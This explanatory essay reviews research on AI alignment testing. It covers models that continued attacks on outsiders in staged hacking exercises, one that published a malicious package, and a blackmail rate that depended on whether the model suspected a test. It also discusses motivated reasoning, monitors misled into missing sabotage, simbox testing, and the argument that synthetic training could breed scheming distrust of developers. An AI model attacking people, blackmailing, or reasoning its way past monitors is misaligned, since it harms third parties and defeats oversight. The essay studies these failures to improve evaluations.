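Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment.

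### Belief or habit?

One possible explanation of these results is that a model acts on its belief about which world it is in, in which case Mythos 5 would have attacked because it thought the maintainer wasn't a real person. Another is that the model formed habits in thousands of exercises where only solving the task counted, and it keeps those habits whichever world it believes it is in.

The best evidence for the first reading comes from a separate set of incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Several Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but through an error they did, and they broke into real systems. One of them, an internal research model, tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped immediately. In another incident, Mythos 5 published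 a malicious package in a public software library. In replays of that run, it also stopped when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, whereas a model acting purely from habit would have carried on.

But belief had less influence than these cases suggest. The internal model kept attacking in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Strong but inconclusive evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it carried on. It also said several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

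The institute's replays are stronger evidence that the attack came from habit. If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was imaginary, statements that changed its answers should have changed its actions at least a little. Many models also attacked without considering whether the harm could be real. Depending on the model, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued the attack.

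Habit may also have shaped what Mythos 5 said it believed. Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. The model also said so more often the further it got into the task. In its September assessment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the other incident, without the task that led up to them. The copies were much more likely to read this evidence as a sign of a real system. The model evidently interpreted the evidence better when its task didn't depend on the answer.

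Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, because those conclusions let them finish more tasks. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. Its training records contained biased reasoning, but such reasoning didn't become more frequent as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

Habit seems to explain Mythos 5's behavior better than belief, which seems to have mattered only when the evidence left no room for doubt. But neither explains why one instruction had an effect that 16 facts did not. Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Both models seem to have been more sensitive to whether they had permission than to whether the target was real. Their training may explain this, since none of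 the exercises contained a real victim and the rules may have been the only limits that mattered. No one has tested that explanation directly.

If a false belief causes such attacks, developers could prevent them by telling a model clearly when it is dealing with the real world. If habit causes them, developers would have to change the exercises, for example by including some in which the right answer is to give up.

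### Can a staged test predict real conduct?

A test can mislead by a large amount if a model behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs. Then

rate in the test = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it thinks the situation is real)

For Opus 4, excluding runs with no conclusion, *s* was about 75%, so the combined blackmail rate was 0.75 × 6.5% + 0.25 × 55.1%, or about 19%. If the model's conclusion caused its behavior, and if it always recognized real situations as real, the rate in deployment would be 55%, nearly three times as high.

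Simulation awareness can also cause the opposite error, because a model may do things to imaginary people that it wouldn't do to real ones. In a second study, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. They also measured how often each model correctly wrote in its reasoning that its software tools' results were fabricated.

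| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Said its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Among OpenAI's three models, the more suspicious ones also attacked more often, so GPT-6 Astra's figure may overstate how often it would attack real people. The researchers note that its attacks were still outside its instructions. Suspicion is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5, which attacked most often but rarely called its results fabricated, and described the outside services as real more often than as simulated.

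The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic thinks better training may explain some of the improvement, and it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. The institute says it can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment, because the newer models may just be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's evidence doesn't rule this out, since the separate evaluation was also staged.

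Two staged tests of the same model can also give very different results. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident from its September assessment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in the institute's exercises. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, but someone who had seen only one of these results would judge the models' safety very differently from someone who had seen only the other. In both models, the harmful actions in Anthropic's test always came after a statement that the environment was simulated. That statement was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations.

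Earlier tests had given no warning of these attacks. In its published assessment, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the institute's exercises, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in most runs and might have attacked more if it had been able to continue.

Asking a model what it would do may be even less informative than staging a scenario. From the same starting point, Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. Tice and colleagues measured alignment with two-choice questions, which test the kind of judgment Mythos 5 showed when asked. That judgment stayed fairly sound even though its conduct didn't.

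Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad conduct seriously even when the model has said the situation is fake, because models also say this about real situations. They cite OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, or about 1 case in 130. Good conduct deserves less weight if the model has recognized a test, since it may behave worse when it isn't being tested.

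A model that is wrong about which world it is in can also mislead whoever is monitoring it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's September assessment, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and that no one was being harmed.

Anthropic says it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has now added one. But unless developers filter out the published accounts of these incidents, later models will train on them and may recognize that exercise too.

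## What would a model do on learning that its world was invented?

A model that has read about staged tests may recognize the next one. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a possible way around this, which is to raise an AI in a *simbox*, a closed simulated world where nobody has heard of computers, and judge its character there before giving it access to our world. An AI that left a simbox would presumably find out that its world had been staged. A language model could similarly discover that some documents in its training data were invented.

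### Growing up in a simbox

Designers would first write a low-technology world, probably a fantasy in which magic replaces technology. Working out how the magic behaves would test an agent's inventiveness, and some spells could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones could resemble Minecraft or eventually the Matrix.

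The agents would grow up in this world, starting with a drive for *empowerment*, which roughly means having many future options. As they learned to model what others want, they would gradually shift, by design, toward empowering others instead of themselves. Human judges would score how an agent behaved when its interests conflicted with other agents', and could also inspect its thoughts. The scores would never reach the agents, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

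In the final test, one agent gains decisive magical power. It can either give up its life to resurrect and empower all the others, or rule forever at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several such worlds and asking which world they would rather live in.

Developers would repeat this with many designs and give the best one a final training run outside the simbox. Most agents would spend their whole lives inside, because the simbox is mainly for testing designs. Cannell allows for a few agents to leave, and they would have to cope with learning that their world was invented. A new agent with the same design would not have to, but it would be trained on different data and might develop a different character.

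The proposal assumes that care for simulated others would extend to real people. Cannell argues that the agents learn the very general lesson of working out what those around them want and helping them get it, so the physics of the simulated world hardly matters.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AI safety*, Byrnes objects that a learned goal only approximates the intended one, and the two tend to diverge in new environments. In a simulated village, giving people more options and giving them good lives would require nearly the same actions. But a powerful AI might find that automatic contracts coordinate people better than friendship does, and then remove people's capacity for friendship. Cannell replied that the AI would also model people's short-term wishes and use a conservative definition of humanity, so it wouldn't change people that much. That could work, but those safeguards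 would also have to carry over to the real world.

### Three ways the test could mislead

An agent might detect the simulation. Cannell thinks this is unlikely, because the agents would lack even the concept of computation, and a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would at best have become a Plato. But to save computing power, a simbox would simulate in detail only what some agent observes. An agent that left a hundred candles burning in an empty house might return to find that they had all shrunk by exactly the same amount, because the program filled in the scene as the door opened. Even without knowing what a computer is, the agent could then suspect that someone arranges its world and may be watching.

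That suspicion could make the final test nearly useless. In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 50 are caring and always pass, and the other 50 are selfish. If the selfish agents suspect nothing and pass 10% of the time, 55 agents pass and 91% of them are caring. If they suspect a test and pass 90% of the time, 95 agents pass and only 53% of them are caring.

An agent's values might also refer to things that don't exist in our world. An agent defines its goal in terms of the things in its picture of the world, so if it replaces that picture, the goal may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences.

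Suppose everyone in the simbox who can feel pain has a visible aura, and an agent learns to protect whoever has one. Real people have no auras. The agent could conclude that nobody here needs protecting, or it could protect whatever looks most like an aura, such as a street lamp, or it could decide that the pain was what mattered all along. All three readings fit its behavior in the simbox, so the judges couldn't have told them apart. De Blanc's agent must work out what its goal means in the new world before it can plan, but a neural network has no written goal to consult. It would probably act on whichever resemblance its training had made strongest.

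Finally, good conduct might depend on a belief that is false in the real world. Suppose an innkeeper in the simbox feeds beggars because a river spirit rewards generosity with good harvests. That reason disappears in our world, where there is no spirit. Another innkeeper, who feeds beggars because they are hungry, would have the same reason here, but the two behave identically in the simbox.

Cannell considers belief in judgment after death a larger challenge than preventing escape, because an agent that expects such judgment has a selfish reason to be good. Human societies have tended to develop such beliefs, so the designers would need religions without divine judgment, or gods who care only about arbitrary rules unrelated to kindness. Cannell takes some encouragement from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers. This requirement would also make it hard to build a simbox for language models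 out of old books, because books written before computers contain a great deal about heaven and hell, even though they contain few clues about simulation.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes almost the opposite. Its "Simulation Theology" would teach an AI that reality is a simulation in which its own survival depends on human prosperity, so deceiving people would be against its interests. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test, without asserting that the worldview is true. Like the innkeeper's generosity, the AI's honesty would be only as secure as the belief behind it, and a capable AI would have the means and a motive to check that belief.

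### A child who finds out

Nobody has raised a capable AI in a simbox, but developers already train language models on invented documents about well-behaved AIs. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, Alexandre Variengien argues that such training could eventually make models mistrust their creators.

The argument starts from the observation that models can detect the documents, because language models write them, nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and models are good at inferring where a text came from. A sufficiently capable model would therefore notice that it had read many fabricated documents about AI. Its character would have to be compatible with noticing this, and its training data contains a familiar character that fits. In many stories, parents raise a child on a false picture of the world because they think the truth is too dangerous. The child finds out, comes to resent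 them, breaks free and fights to liberate other children. *The Matrix* has a similar plot.

This is a form of persona selection, and the rebellious child would also fit the real research papers on controlling untrusted AIs. Variengien expects a model with this character to be prone to scheming. Variengien would prefer honest training data, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out ethical principles without trying to change the model's beliefs about the world.

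Variengien calls the argument speculative. Critics in the same discussion called it shaky and pointed out that no experiment supports it. One critic argued that a model with no particular starting character is more likely to resent later training than a model with a good character is to resent the training that produced it. The same critic cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that a document's apparent source made little difference to whether a model believed it.

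Another critic doubted that the model would make the discovery in the way the argument requires. It would have to understand its situation while still reading the documents, or recall them later in great detail. By then it would have read many other synthetic texts, such as ones written to teach it about machine learning, and would have no reason to single out those about good AIs. It is also unclear why a model would expect its training data to be natural, since cost, quality and availability shape every corpus.

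Variengien accepts that a base model has no character that could object. Variengien thinks the problem starts in post-training, when a character emerges and uses what the model learned earlier to reason about how its developers made it. Variengien also expects models to care about the difference between texts that teach a skill and texts that change their picture of the world.

### Does the amount of text matter?

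Variengien's main reply was about scale. Slocum and colleagues trained on about 20 million tokens for each claim, and Variengien estimates that Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments on reliable sources used about 2 million. The post's figure for alignment pretraining is 11 billion, 550 times the larger amount. Findings from small experiments may not hold at that scale, and a model would find it harder to overlook so much fabricated text.

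This is a fair point, but developers may not need that much text. Tice and colleagues got about the same benefit by adding roughly 500 million tokens at the end of training, only 25 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used.

Evidence on whether models recognize synthetic documents is mixed. Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate how realistic their documents were. For most subjects, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning attached. When trained on the documents, it still came to believe most of their claims. Either the model doesn't consider realism while learning, or its assessment has little influence on what it learns.

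Training on the documents also seems to make models less able to recognize them as synthetic. Trained models rated the documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original Llama did, and sometimes as more realistic than real web pages. This counts against the backfire argument, which depends on a model looking back on the documents and recognizing them as synthetic. A stronger model might still do so. When the researchers revised the documents further, the trained models found them slightly more realistic, but Claude Sonnet 4 found them more synthetic.

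The most relevant behavioral evidence comes from OpenAI, whose model did no worse on chat tests after being trained on invented documents about good AIs. If the documents had produced a resentful character, some of those tests should have shown it. But the model was small by current standards, and the team wasn't looking for resentment. Such training could still backfire in future models, though there is no direct evidence that it would and a little evidence that it wouldn't.

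### When the belief goes, does the value go too?

No one seems to have published an experiment that teaches a model a value along with a false belief, corrects the belief, and then tests whether the value remains. The closest results suggest that beliefs and behavior are only loosely connected in current models.

The documents that Jose and Stastny used changed what their model said about cheating but didn't prevent the wider misalignment. Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it, and Mythos 5 kept attacking a target that it could recognize as a real person. Telling a model the truth may not even correct the belief, since Slocum and colleagues' models mostly kept their beliefs when challenged.

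A current model that learned its world was invented would therefore probably change what it says about its training more than how it acts. This is reassuring when the model behaves well, but it also means that developers can't count on fixing bad behavior by explaining that the world was invented. A more capable model might act more consistently on its beliefs, which would put values that depend on false beliefs at greater risk.

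### What developers might owe a deceived model

Deceiving an AI could also be wrong in itself if the AI has interests. Nobody knows whether it would have interests, but Cannell thinks the possibility justifies some cheap precautions, such as avoiding or faking pain in simboxes where possible and archiving every agent of moral worth so that someone can revive it later. Cannell estimates that storing a mind of about 10 terabytes would cost roughly $100 a year, and running one could eventually cost about $10 a year in electricity.

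Cannell's general rule is to treat simulated agents as we would want to be treated if we were simulated, but to weigh this against the danger of losing control to a selfish AI. For now, Cannell gives that danger more weight. None of the precautions includes telling the agents that they are simulated, because that would spoil the test. The agents therefore can't consent to the test.

Documents about good AIs don't require this kind of secrecy. Several people in the backfire discussion, including Variengien, favored telling models that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. One critic doubted that this would make the training less effective. Anthropic's experience supports the critic's view, since its stories were openly fictional and still reduced misbehavior.

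But a disclosure helps only if the model retains it. Penman's warning labels had almost no effect, so a developer could label every story as fiction and still produce a model that treats the stories as fact. Editing the gradient might work better, but nobody seems to have tried it with stories about AI.

### An experiment that would help

Researchers could start with the refund assistant. They would train two copies of a model, each on a different set of documents about AI clerks who treat customers fairly. Both sets describe a world where a national registry, which doesn't exist in reality, inspects every refund, and both mention it equally often. In one set, the clerks are fair because the registry shuts down unfair ones. In the other, they are fair because wrongly refusing a refund costs the customer money.

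The researchers would then train both copies on further documents showing that there is no registry, and check that the belief has gone. Finally, they would measure how often each copy makes the fair decision when an unfair one would save the shop money:

dependence on the belief = drop when the registry was the reason − drop when harm was the reason

If fair decisions fell from 90% to 50% in the first copy and from 90% to 85% in the second, the dependence would be 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Subtracting the second drop removes the effect of the extra training.

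Varying the training format would also be useful. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs on similar content to test whether values taught through documents generalize better. The same comparison here could show whether values taught through documents also persist better after correction.

To test the backfire argument, researchers would need other groups of models. Some groups would discover after post-training that their developers had invented part of their training data, perhaps by finding the files that record how and why the developers wrote it. The researchers would then measure whether the models report honestly to their developers and leave monitoring software alone.

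| Invented training data | How the model learns of it | Variengien's argument predicts | The critics' replies predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about good AIs | Discovers it later | The most distrust | Little distrust |
| Documents about good AIs | Developers tell it from the start | Less distrust | Little distrust |
| Programming exercises | Discovers it later | Little distrust | Little distrust |

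Repeating this with 20 million, 200 million and 2 billion tokens, in models of different abilities, would test Variengien's point about scale. If distrust grew with both the number of tokens and the model's ability, that would be strong evidence for the argument. Finding no distrust would be weaker evidence against it, because the argument is about models more capable than those most researchers can afford to retrain, and a model that mistrusted its developers might hide it.
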